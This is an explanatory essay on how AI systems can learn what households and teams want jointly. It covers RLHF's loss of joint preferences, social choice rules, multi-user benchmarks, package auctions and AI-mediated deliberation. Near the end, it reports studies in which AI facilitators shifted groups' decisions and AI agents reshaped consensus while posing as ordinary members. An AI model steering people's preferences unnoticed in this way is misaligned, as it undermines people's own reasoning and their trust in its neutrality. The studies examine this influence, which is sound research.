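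3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model responds to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores the results. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

The second step needs a way to turn choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers response y to response z depends only on the difference between their rewards:

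P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare responses. To save money, it assigned most comparisons to a single contractor each. The contractors tried to infer what the prompt's writer wanted without seeing how that person would use the answer. A typical piece of data was therefore one contractor's opinion of some responses to one prompt, based on a guess about what one user wanted. The preferences of others in that user's household could affect the judgment only if the contractor thought of them.

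### Two parents and one evening

In an invented example much simpler than real training, a couple with a toddler wants exactly one parent at home in the evening. An evening is worth 1 to each parent if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. An assistant plans each parent's evening separately, and learns by asking each parent only whether they would rather be at home or out.

Suppose the father is at home on half of all evenings, whatever the mother does. The table shows what her options are worth.

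| Mother's evening | Father at home | Father out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Out | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The mother chooses to stay home when the father is out and to go out when he is home. She picks each option in half of her comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 50% only when the two rewards are equal, so the learned difference is zero. The same happens with the father. Both parents care a great deal, but their answers look like those of people who don't mind either way.

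Training on this reward would not change the assistant's behavior. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of the third step, in which a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training follows the reward. When the rewards are equal, the probabilities stay the same. If the assistant sent each parent out 80% of the time before training, independently of the other, it will still leave the toddler alone on 64% of evenings and get the right result on 32%.

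The result can be worse when the parents don't split their evenings equally between staying home and going out. If each parent goes out on 70% of evenings, going out wins 70% of the comparisons, and its learned reward is 0.85 higher than the reward for staying home. An assistant that always picks the option with the higher reward will send both parents out every night. Without any coordination, the parents' own habits would have left exactly one of them at home on 42% of evenings.

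Real parents would coordinate. If they always do, and they rate the evenings they actually had, every evening gets a 1 no matter who stayed in. The average rating is then 1 for staying home and 1 for going out, so the difference is again zero. Collecting more ratings or using a larger network wouldn't help, because the reward model has no information about where the other parent was.

### Comparing whole plans

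Now suppose the assistant asks the parents to compare plans for both of them, such as "mother at home, father out" and "both out". If their choices follow the same Bradley-Terry formula as before, with values of 1 and 0, they will pick the plan with one parent at home 73% of the time, and the reward model will learn a difference of 1. It can represent this preference because it scores each plan as a whole instead of adding up a score for each parent.

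Another solution is to put the missing fact in the prompt. A reward model scores the prompt and response together, so it can learn that the mother should stay at home when the father is out. This works if the father's plans for the evening are already fixed.

As in the two-school example, either parent could make these comparisons. So could a contractor, who hardly needs to know the family to see that a toddler shouldn't be alone. If someone asks a chatbot to plan a family evening, each response is already a joint plan, so ordinary RLHF can reward the sensible ones and thereby teach the model about groups.

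A contractor's judgments are less useful when families want different things, because nobody can tell from a short prompt whether a particular family would rather split two siblings between schools or send both to the less popular one. A parent who writes the prompt may also describe what the family wants without checking with the other parent. This information is missing because of what people compare and who compares it, so changing the training formula would not recover it.

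### Does a separate reward model for each person help?

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes a growing literature in which researchers argue that a single aggregate preference is inadequate when users disagree systematically. It lists several ways to learn a reward for each user without starting from scratch. Some methods describe each person by a few numbers, some treat each person as a mixture of a few types, and others give everyone the same features with different weights.

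*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes several ways a personal reward model can then influence the assistant. Developers can train a separate version of the language model, or a small add-on, for each user. They can also keep one language model and use the personal reward to steer it as it writes, or to pick the highest-scoring of several responses.

None of this helps the two parents if each still compares only their own evenings, because each parent's personal reward model learns a difference of zero. Personalisation prevents one person's tastes from distorting another's results, but these parents have the same preference. Their comparisons leave out the other parent's half of the plan. If either parent compared whole plans, their personal reward model would represent the preference correctly.

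Personal reward models would be more useful if the parents disagreed, for example about who should go out more often. But learning even one person's preferences is difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses that are equally good in general but only one of which suits the particular user, and the best current models struggled. A household assistant would have to learn each person's preferences over combinations, which are more numerous than single options.

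Pluralistic training, which tries to respect a range of views, has a similar limitation. A model might learn that a parent can reasonably spend an evening at home or out. That is true of each parent, but a couple who followed this advice could both go out and leave their child alone.

### What social choice theory adds

When raters disagree, fitting one reward to their answers amounts to using a rule for aggregating their preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that this rule is close to the Borda rule, which scores each response by its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. With unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores it can assign, the Bradley-Terry method ranks responses in exactly the same order as the Borda rule.

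Suppose raters compare three plans for families with a toddler: one parent stays in, everyone goes out together, or the parents go out and hire a babysitter. The table lists the plans in this order.

| | One stays in | Everyone goes out | Babysitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by 60% of raters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Ranking by 40% of raters | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Comparisons won against the other plans | 60% | 70% | 20% |

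The reward model ranks going out together first, although 60% of raters would rather have one parent stay in. Before training, some developers keep only the majority's answer to each comparison. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule from the previous section, under which one parent staying in would rank first.

The result can also depend on how many wordings of the same plan the language model produces. If it produces four wordings of the first plan, and raters are evenly split between them, each one wins 54% of its comparisons, while going out together wins only 52%. This reverses the order of the two plans, although nobody's preferences have changed.

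These are good reasons to choose an aggregation rule deliberately. But in the two parents' separate answers, home and out each win half the time, so any rule that treats the two options alike produces a tie.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) start from decisions that affect several people. They describe each decision by a list of features and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. They use Harsanyi's theorem to justify making the system's objective a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

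Whether this works for the parents depends on the features. Let m be 1 if the mother is at home and 0 if she is out, and let f be the same for the father. With only these two features, utility has the form am + bf, so the mother's being at home is always worth a, wherever the father is. Adding their product, mf, as a third feature solves the problem, because

m + f − 2mf

equals 1 when exactly one parent is at home and 0 otherwise. Wojtowicz and colleagues allow for such additions, and their results apply unchanged to the longer list. The theory doesn't tell a designer which products to include, however.

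The paper's main idea is to summarise a system by its impact, which measures how much of each feature its choices deliver compared with choosing at random. Suppose the assistant must choose between a plan with one parent at home and a plan with both out. If it gives the feature "exactly one at home" a weight of 1, it picks the first plan 73% of the time, compared with 50% at random. Its impact on that feature is therefore 0.23, and each parent gains 0.23 in utility. As the weight grows, the gain approaches its maximum of 0.5.

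Because each person's gain is a weighted sum of the impacts, a designer can see who benefits and who loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise the total gain while limiting the harm to any individual or group. If both parents in a couple enjoy going out, such a limit could stop the assistant from always choosing the same one to stay home.

But the total is an average over separate decisions. If the assistant decides on the mother's evening and then the father's, the value of the second decision can't depend on the first unless the description of the second mentions the first. A designer would have to include the first answer in that description or treat the evening as one decision. The paper's data cover kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, language model responses and trolley problems, so they don't show how well the approach would work for families.

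### Should AI systems follow preferences at all?

Some critics think that collecting or combining preferences better would still leave out too much. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that most alignment methods treat preferences as "asocial", meaning independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. They discuss models in which one person's utility depends partly on another's, but consider these only a partial solution.

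The two parents show one reason such models can fail. Suppose the mother's utility is her own score for the evening plus some fraction of the father's. If the scores come from separate comparisons, each is the same for staying in and going out, so adding a fraction of one to the other still gives no reason to choose either. The fraction represents how much she cares about what he wants, but her preference depends on where he is.

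Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A household assistant could have a norm against leaving a toddler alone. Since this norm applies to the whole plan, it would rule out sending both parents out. It wouldn't stop the assistant from keeping both parents at home, which this couple also wants to avoid but other couples might enjoy. A general norm can cover what nearly all families need, but the assistant has to learn a family's other preferences from that family.

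Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward can be appropriate for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value off against another. Planning a couple's evenings seems to be such a task. Their stronger criticisms concern assistants that help someone with many parts of life over a long period.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preferences "reduce social meanings to private utilities". They grant that a model of preferences can include concern for others, norms and social roles, but think it does so unnaturally and sometimes can't represent people who reason as members of a group, as in Sugden's account of team reasoning. For the two parents, though, an ordinary utility over whole plans is enough to represent what they want.

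A second criticism by Edelman and colleagues is more relevant to groups. A ranking records what people prefer but not why. Suppose two couples with toddlers give identical rankings because both want exactly one parent at home in the evening. The first couple needs someone to watch the toddler, and the second can afford for only one of them to go out. If each toddler spends a night at the grandparents', both parents in the first couple can go out, but the second couple still can't afford it. A reward model trained only on rankings from ordinary evenings can't tell the couples apart.

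More comparisons could cover that case, but nobody can anticipate every change in a family's circumstances. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent values together with their justifications and social context. They say this work is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations.

They are also sceptical of simply writing values down in ordinary language, because vague principles leave too much to interpretation. But for this couple, one sentence would probably be enough: "While our toddler is at home, exactly one of us needs to be there." A modern assistant can use this information even if nobody trained a reward model on it. The practical question is whether an assistant can gather such information from several people and act on it correctly.

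### How well do assistants serve several people?

Most chat systems have a single slot for "the user". When several people write to the same assistant, developers usually put all the messages in that slot and label each with its sender's name. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in this format with simulated office workers.

In the first test, the models received conflicting instructions, such as a chief executive's order to halt a project and an engineer's request to continue it. They had to decide which instructions to follow and then carry them out. In the second, they had to guard confidential information while answering questions from people with permission to see it. In the third, they had to find a meeting time by asking people when they were free. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the strongest models.

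| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Helping authorised people | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. Scheduling was the hardest task, especially when people didn't reveal all their constraints at once. GLM-5.3, the best at scheduling, succeeded 85.2% of the time with full information and 75.0% with partial information. Weaker models often settled on a time before asking everyone.

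These problems could also arise in a family, but the tests leave out much of what makes family decisions difficult. The correct answer to a conflict depended on rank, and usually neither parent outranks the other. A meeting also requires everyone to be free at the same time, whereas the two parents need one of them to be busy at home while the other goes out. Yang and colleagues explain that they tested whether models follow explicit rules and left the general problem of combining preferences for later work.

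Calendars don't always show this need. The parent looking after the toddler may have nothing written down for the evening and so appear to be free. An assistant that checks both parents' calendars could therefore book that parent a dinner and leave nobody at home with the child.

The problem could be worse if each parent has a separate assistant. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) can be used to test such arrangements. Each agent manages one private calendar and can't see the others, so the agents have to negotiate. The benchmark measures how much they disrupt existing plans, how fairly they share the burden and how much private information they reveal. The parents' agents would also need to know that the mother can go out because the father's evening is empty. *PEARL* (2026) presents an assistant trained to resolve calendar conflicts and acknowledges that its structured preference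 rules omit interpersonal context.

### Planning a trip for a whole group

Travel planning comes closer to the decisions families make together. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 650 trips in China for groups of two to six simulated people, using real places and prices. Of these groups, 196 are parents with children or grandparents, and 30 are couples travelling alone. The travellers reveal their preferences only if the assistant asks or a plan violates something they feel strongly about.

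Of the nine models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro discovered 64% of the travellers' preferences, and none of the others found more than 31%. No model produced a valid itinerary more than 12% of the time. A valid itinerary had to pass nine checks, such as having a hotel for every night and visiting attractions during opening hours. GPT-5.1 received high marks for its conversation, but only 1% of its plans were valid, so a pleasant group discussion is poor evidence of a good plan.

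Such failures would also affect a family with entirely separable preferences. What the benchmark can measure about joint preferences depends on how it scores a trip. Each traveller has a table of preferences about matters such as transport, food and attractions. Satisfying a strong wish earns 2 points and a mild one 1 point, and violating dislikes loses points in the same way. To get the group's score, the benchmark adds up the travellers' points, subtracts 1 each time the group splits in two, and divides the result by the number of travellers.

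The benchmark's deduction for splitting up is an interaction term, but it is the same for every group. If a split lets one person see a place on their must-visit list without affecting the others, the group gains 2 points for the visit and loses 1 for the split. The split therefore raises the score even for a family that travelled mainly to spend time together. For friends who enjoy exploring separately, the deduction is too large. Kuno and colleagues used families' applications in Koriyama to estimate how much separating siblings matters to them, whereas Cheng and colleagues included their penalty because splitting makes planning easier.

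A traveller's table also cannot record that a couple would enjoy a temple only if they went together, so an assistant could discover every preference in this benchmark and still miss that one.

### Is there evidence of harm to households?

A few projects have designed assistants for people who live together. One assistant in *MAP* (2025) has instructions that include a normal temperature of 70 degrees, agreed on by all the roommates. This is a simple way to record an agreement separately from each person's preferences. A care-home robot in the same project settles conflicts by serving residents in alphabetical order, which is predictable but unrelated to what they need.

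*Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) reports that 36 volunteers gave a prototype household assistant an average rating of 4.2 out of 5. The rating doesn't show whether their households made better joint decisions, since each member of a household can be happy with the assistant's answers to them while the members' plans clash.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when assistants built for one user involve other people. It identifies 118 distinct risks, 31 of them in companies and other organisations and only 6 in households and families. These counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study, so they don't mean that homes are safer.

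The problems the review describes at home mostly concern identity and privacy. For example, an assistant may attribute one person's history to someone else, or a shared account may let parents read their children's conversations. Even on privacy, *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026) finds limited evidence about how families resolve disagreements over who can see a child's chats.

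Chen and colleagues also looked for solutions and found no method that had reliably turned several people's preferences and negotiated limits into a plan that was both workable and fair. Their finding is evidence of an unsolved design problem, but it doesn't show how often the problem hurts families or how much of it RLHF causes.

The closest real evidence of the two-parent mistake comes from Koriyama, where a statistical model underestimated how much families dislike travelling because it treated siblings separately. The study did not involve a chatbot. None of the studies of assistants compares real households using a system trained on separate answers with similar households using one trained on whole plans. The two-parent example shows that training on separate answers can lose a joint preference completely, but nobody has measured how often this happens to families who use AI assistants.

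## How can a system learn what a household or team wants jointly?

Asking people about whole plans prevents the two-parent mistake, but it can take far more questions. Suppose four people each have five options. Scoring each person's options separately takes 20 questions. Scoring every combination of two people's options takes 150 more, because there are six pairs of people and 25 combinations per pair. Scoring every joint outcome takes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. That is too many to ask about a weekend, so a practical system has to work out which combinations matter and ask only about those.

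### Asking fewer questions

A generalised additive utility adds up scores for small groups of people or items, where a separable one adds up scores for individuals:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₘ(xₘ)

Each xⱼ is the part of the outcome that concerns one small group, and the groups can overlap. If the parents' plans affect each other and the children's plans affect each other, but neither pair's plans affect the other's, two tables of 25 numbers replace the 625. If all that matters beyond the separate scores is whether the children are together, adding a single bonus to those scores is enough.

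*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) applies this to choosing a rental car, with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible configurations. The model has 13 groups of at most five attributes each, which reduces the problem to 378 numbers. Most questions cover one group while holding related attributes fixed, because people struggle to weigh more than five or six attributes at once. A few questions about complete cars then put the groups on a common scale.

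The method doesn't need all 378 numbers. It looks for the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most a person could lose by accepting that option, given their answers so far. It then selects a question whose answer could reduce this loss.

The two-school family shows why this saves effort. Suppose a system has learned that each child's place is worth 2 at school A and 1 at school B, but only that the bonus for sharing a school is between 0 and 6. If A has room for both children, sending both there is best whatever the bonus is, so the system doesn't need to ask. If A has one place left, sending both to B is worth between 2 and 8, and splitting them is worth 3. Choosing B for both could leave the family at most 1 worse off than splitting them, while splitting them could leave it up to 5 worse off. Sending both to B is therefore the safer choice, and asking the parents whether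 they prefer it to a split would show which is better.

In simulations of the car problem, fewer than 40 questions cut the maximum regret by about five sixths. No real people took part, however. Braziunas and Boutilier also assumed that the system already knew which attributes interacted, and that may be the hardest thing to find out with a real family.

One solution is to ask directly. In a conditional preference network, which Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) describe in *CP-nets*, the user says, for each part of an outcome, which other parts could change their preference about it, then ranks the options for each case. For example, a diner might want white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Parents could say they want the older child at A if the younger one is at A, and at B if the younger one is at B, and likewise for the younger child. These answers contain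 no numbers, but they imply that having both children at B is better than either split. They don't show whether having both at A is better than having both at B.

### Two processors and a dataset

Teams that share equipment have similar preferences about resources. Suppose a lab has two processors and one dataset that only one team can use at a time. The first team values all three together at 15 and anything less at nothing. A second team would pay up to 6 for one processor, and a third up to 2 for the dataset.

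If the lab asks what each item is worth alone, the first team will honestly answer zero for each and get nothing. If the lab auctions the items separately, the team might split its 15 evenly and bid 5 on each. The second team then outbids it for one processor. The first team wins the other processor and the dataset, and may pay 10 for two things it can't use.

A package bid avoids both problems. The team offers 15 for all three items and nothing for a smaller set. The lab can compare this bid with the 8 that the other teams would pay in total, and give the first team everything it needs.

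Google tried package bids with its engineering teams in the late 2000s. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, explain that processors in a particular place are "probably not useful" without memory, disk space and network capacity in the same place. Each team listed the bundles it would accept, often in different locations, and the most it would pay for any one of them. Software then ran a simulated auction:

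1. Each resource starts at a price that reflects how heavily teams already use it.
2. For each team, the software picks the cheapest bundle on its list, or nothing if that bundle costs more than the team's limit.
3. If teams want more of a resource than is available, its price rises and the software repeats the second step.
4. When nothing is in short supply, the remaining teams get their bundles, and all pay the same price per unit.

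With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, this took a few minutes. Stokely and colleagues report that teams moved from crowded clusters to emptier ones. Some paid large premiums to stay because adapting their software to another cluster would have been expensive.

But package bids don't guarantee the best allocation. In the lab example, the second team drops out once the price of a processor passes 6, and the third drops out once the price of the dataset passes 2. The first team therefore pays just over 14, which is within its limit. If the package were worth only 13 to the first team, it would drop out, even though giving it the package would still be the most valuable use of the equipment. This happens because the second team's bid for one processor raises the price of both. Stokely and colleagues rejected a well-known alternative because it was too slow to compute and didn't produce uniform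 prices.

### Sharing resources without prices

Teams that need resources in fixed proportions have what economists call Leontief preferences. If a job takes two processors and 1 GB of memory, then

number of jobs = the smaller of (processors ÷ 2) and (gigabytes ÷ 1)

so extra memory is worthless without more processors. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed a rule for sharing resources among such teams. A team's dominant resource is the one it needs the largest share of, relative to the total supply. The rule gives every team an equal share of its own dominant resource.

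Suppose two teams share 12 processors and 18 GB of memory.

| | Needs per job | Jobs if the teams split everything equally | Jobs under the rule | Resources under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 2 processors, 1 GB | 3 | 4 | 8 processors, 4 GB |
| Team 2 | 1 processor, 3 GB | 3 | 4 | 4 processors, 12 GB |

Under the rule, the first team gets two thirds of the processors and the second gets two thirds of the memory. Both do better than they would with half of everything.

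Ghodsi and colleagues point out that a team can't gain by lying about its needs. If the first team claimed to need 3 GB per job, the memory would run out sooner. The team would get 6 processors and 9 GB, enough for only three of its real jobs, with 6 GB it couldn't use.

The rule works for resources that a lab can divide finely, so it can't allocate the single dataset. It also doesn't account for how valuable each team's jobs are, and *Fair and Efficient Multi-resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* notes that it can perform poorly on total welfare.

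### Choosing course schedules

Business students also want packages, since two courses may complement each other or cover the same ground. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that the Wharton School introduced for about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester. Students score each course from 0 to 100, and can add or subtract up to 200 points for any pair of courses. Each student then gets a nearly equal budget of fake money. Software searches for prices at which the courses don't overfill, and gives each student the best schedule they can afford.

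A laboratory test persuaded Wharton to replace its auction with the system, and student surveys before and after the change showed large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness. In *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?* (2017), Budish and Kessler conclude that people reported their preferences "accurately enough" for the system to work, although their mistakes did real harm.

*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) describes those mistakes in detail. The test offered 25 courses, or 300 possible pairs. On average, students scored only half the courses and adjusted 1.08 pairs, and the median student adjusted none. About 16% would have preferred a different schedule from the one they got. Some students may not have cared about combinations, but others probably found the task too hard. Few parents used the free-text box on Koriyama's daycare form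 either, so optional fields for joint preferences seem a poor way to measure how common those preferences are.

Soumalias and colleagues propose following the form with questions about which of two complete schedules a student prefers. A model of each student's preferences selects the questions. In simulations based on the laboratory data, ten such questions raised average utility by 7% to 11% and the worst-off student's utility by 17% to 29%.

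Language models could make this easier by letting people describe what they want in their own words. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, tested assistants that bid for packages of items on a person's behalf. The best design reached nearly efficient results with a fifth of the questions that an established method needed.

Course Match handles cases where the value of one course to a student depends on which other courses that student gets. A similar form could cover a household, with members' outcomes in place of courses, but the designer would have to decide who should fill it in.

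### Whom should the system ask?

There are four main options, and each can miss something.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one representative | Shared routines and constraints | What the others want, especially if they disagree |
| Ask members separately about joint outcomes | Disagreement, and wishes people won't voice in front of each other | Agreements, compromises and how the group settles disputes |
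| Interview members together | What they can agree on | Views that members keep to themselves |
| Observe joint choices | What the group does when the consequences are real | Whether it had a better option, and who gave way |

Asking one representative is easiest and often good enough for facts such as who has the car. It's riskier for preferences, since even long-standing couples in the Norfolk experiments predicted each other poorly. Interviewing each member separately avoids this problem, but couples sometimes make a joint choice that neither partner made alone.

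Joint interviews have a different weakness, because groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that the whole group had and two that no other member had. Groups could identify the best candidate only by combining their private facts. Without help, groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private facts about the best candidate, and all three members chose that candidate in only 32.6% of groups.

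Other groups were helped by a language model that wasn't given the right answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when people agreed too quickly. The success rate rose to 56.5%, whether the model messaged the whole group or each member individually. Groups mentioned 2.3 private facts about the best candidate when the model messaged everyone together, and 1.9 when it messaged members individually, which was not significantly more than without help.

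Some of the improvement may have come from greater agreement, since success required a unanimous choice and groups with help were much more likely to be unanimous. The task also had a correct answer, whereas a family's choice of holiday usually doesn't. But the basic problem applies to families too. If only the father knows that his shifts will change in June, it may never come up in a joint interview.

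A system can observe people's choices instead of interviewing them, but choices don't always reflect preferences. *Aggregation* gives the example of a smart pantry that learns to stock Doritos because someone always eats them, although that person would rather eat something healthier. In a shared kitchen, the pantry might have no record of who ate them.

A sensible compromise is to ask members separately about a few whole plans, then bring them together to discuss only the plans they disagree about. The separate answers would also record what each person wanted before the discussion.

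### When AI drafts the group's position

Some joint preferences don't exist until people talk. A family may not consider moving abroad until one parent gets a job offer there, so no earlier interview could have recorded whether the family wanted to move. AI systems can now take part in such discussions by drafting a position for the group.

The best-known is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each discussion took about 15 minutes:

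1. Members privately write down their opinions.
2. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the most promising drafts, which the members then rank themselves.
4. Members privately criticise the winning statement. The system drafts revised versions, and the members vote again.

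In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, who had some training and could earn a bonus for winning. Members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time.

People also agreed more after discussions with the system. Groups became less evenly split, with the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue growing by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in a comparison experiment where people only read and rated each other's opinions. The system took minority views into account as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms.

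### Does the system find a joint preference or make one?

The voting step is meant to find a position that members would already support. It uses predicted rankings of whole statements, so it resembles asking people separately about joint outcomes and then applying an aggregation rule. But the rankings cover only statements the model drafted, and people's views can change as they read them. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of discussions.

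Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Separate groups shifted in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The groups may have responded to similar arguments, or the AI may have pushed them all the same way. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that groups moved further when more of the drafts favoured one side. This makes a simple bias less likely, but a draft can also influence people through what it emphasises or omits.

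*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that adding an AI to a group discussion can change the result, which shouldn't happen if the group already has a settled preference and the AI merely finds it. In the larger study, 225 groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities, and their decisions affected real donations. Each group did this three times, in random order: once without AI, once with an AI that summarised the discussion, and once with an AI that looked for problems such as premature agreement.

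Neither AI significantly increased agreement, which was already high without AI. But both changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summariser and 5.5 points lower with the other AI. Transcripts suggest that the AIs made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the exact figures need confirmation.

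The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which unaided groups varied more. This fits the idea that an AI influences a group most when the group has no settled preference. A couple with a long-standing agreement about holidays may therefore be harder to steer than three strangers with five minutes to choose between charities.

Participants' approval isn't a reliable sign that an AI has found what they wanted. In the charity study, people preferred having the AI and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation were no more equal. Showing that an AI doesn't change people's minds more than an ordinary discussion would isn't enough either, because people could move the same distance in different directions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that opinions moved about the same distance overall whether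 or not people first reflected with an AI, but groups that did ended up closer together.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that AI agents can change a group's consensus just by taking part as ordinary members, and that the result may look like one the group reached without them.

These systems probably both find compromises that members already prefer and help create preferences where there were none. Creating a preference isn't necessarily a fault, since families do the same when they talk something over and reach an agreement. Some critics object more to the pursuit of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together.

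A household could test for an AI's influence by asking for several drafts, including one that sets out the disagreement, and by letting each person reconsider privately a few days later. If the household's choice changes with the draft, the AI has helped form the preference.

### Exaggeration and effort

People may also misreport their preferences to get their way. Suppose Ana and Ben score two holidays out of 10, and an assistant picks the one with the higher total. Ana gives the seaside 6 and the mountains 4, while Ben gives them 3 and 7. The mountains win by 11 to 9. If Ana changes her scores to 10 and 0, the seaside wins by 13 to 7.

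An earlier version of the Habermas Machine combined strengths of preference in this way. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that this approach may be more vulnerable to people who overstate their feelings. The later version uses rankings, so people can't exaggerate a score. But rankings also can't show that one person cares much more than another, and people can still misreport their order when there are three or more options.

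Package requests also let a team lie by claiming that its processors are useless without the dataset when it merely wants both. Prices discourage this, because the team may have to buy the whole package or go without. Course Match relies partly on its size to discourage lying, since one student among 1,700 has little influence on prices. A blog post, *Further progress on course allocation, by Budish, Gao, Othman, Rubinstein and Zhang* (2023), reports that students can still sometimes gain by misreporting, though the opportunities are hard to find and the problem seems fixable. A family of four lacks the protection of size, because each person's answer can change the result. It may have to rely on members knowing each other well enough to spot an exaggeration.

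People still need time to give honest answers. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators speed up the mediator's work but leave participants with just as much to read and write. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, but a representative first has to learn what its user wants, including which combinations matter. Fifteen minutes of writing and voting is reasonable when a family is choosing schools for two children, but few families would spend that long picking a film.

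## When should a joint preference not be followed?

Even when a system knows what a household or team wants, acting on that preference may be wrong, because it can be bad for some members or for people outside the group.

### Do only individuals count?

Most philosophers who study group agents accept normative individualism, which *Five Elements of Normative Ethics* defines as the view that moral norms and values ultimately get their justification only from the individuals concerned. List and Pettit hold it too. On their view, the family whose votes committed it to a move that all three members opposed may really have decided to move, but moving is good only if it is good for the mother, father or daughter.

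The usual argument against groups having interests that matter in themselves is that only beings with feelings can have such interests, and groups have no feelings. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, replies that groups can have feelings through their members. If a university drops in the international rankings, a lecturer who privately doesn't care may still feel humiliated as a member of staff, because the university's culture expects it. Collins argues that this humiliation belongs to the university, since the concern behind it comes from the university's point of view and not the lecturer's. The university may then have a right not to be humiliated for no reason.

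One objection is that the only experience here is the lecturer's. Collins agrees, but says that an emotion also includes beliefs and concerns, which in this case are the university's. Even if she is right, little follows for a household assistant, because she thinks individuals' rights will often override those of groups, and a right not to suffer humiliation doesn't entitle a group to get what it wants.

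*Group Agents and Moral Status* (Lovett and Riedener, 2021) argues that people have an interest in doing things well together as part of a group, such as running a restaurant with friends. On this view, someone who grew up in an orphanage should help it years later, even if all the staff have changed, because the new staff have an interest in its success. But the interest depends on taking part willingly, so an enslaved cook has no such interest in the restaurant's success. By the same reasoning, a family's plans matter partly because its members want to succeed together, and they matter less for a member who has no choice about taking part.

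A joint preference can also be useful evidence of what is good for the members, even if it has no weight of its own. Sarch (2015) discusses a similar defence of welfare economics by Hausman and McPherson, who hold that people's preferences are good but fallible evidence of their well-being. Sarch objects that they must still show that these preferences are reliable enough. The reliability of a joint preference depends on whether each member knew the alternatives, thought about their own interests and could safely have disagreed.

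### When "the family" means one person

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, describes households as a mixture of cooperation and conflict. Everyone gains from living together, but the members still have to divide the gains. He argues that a person tends to get less if

- they would be worse off if cooperation broke down
- they attach less value to their own well-being when they think about their interests
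- others see them as contributing less, whatever they actually contribute.

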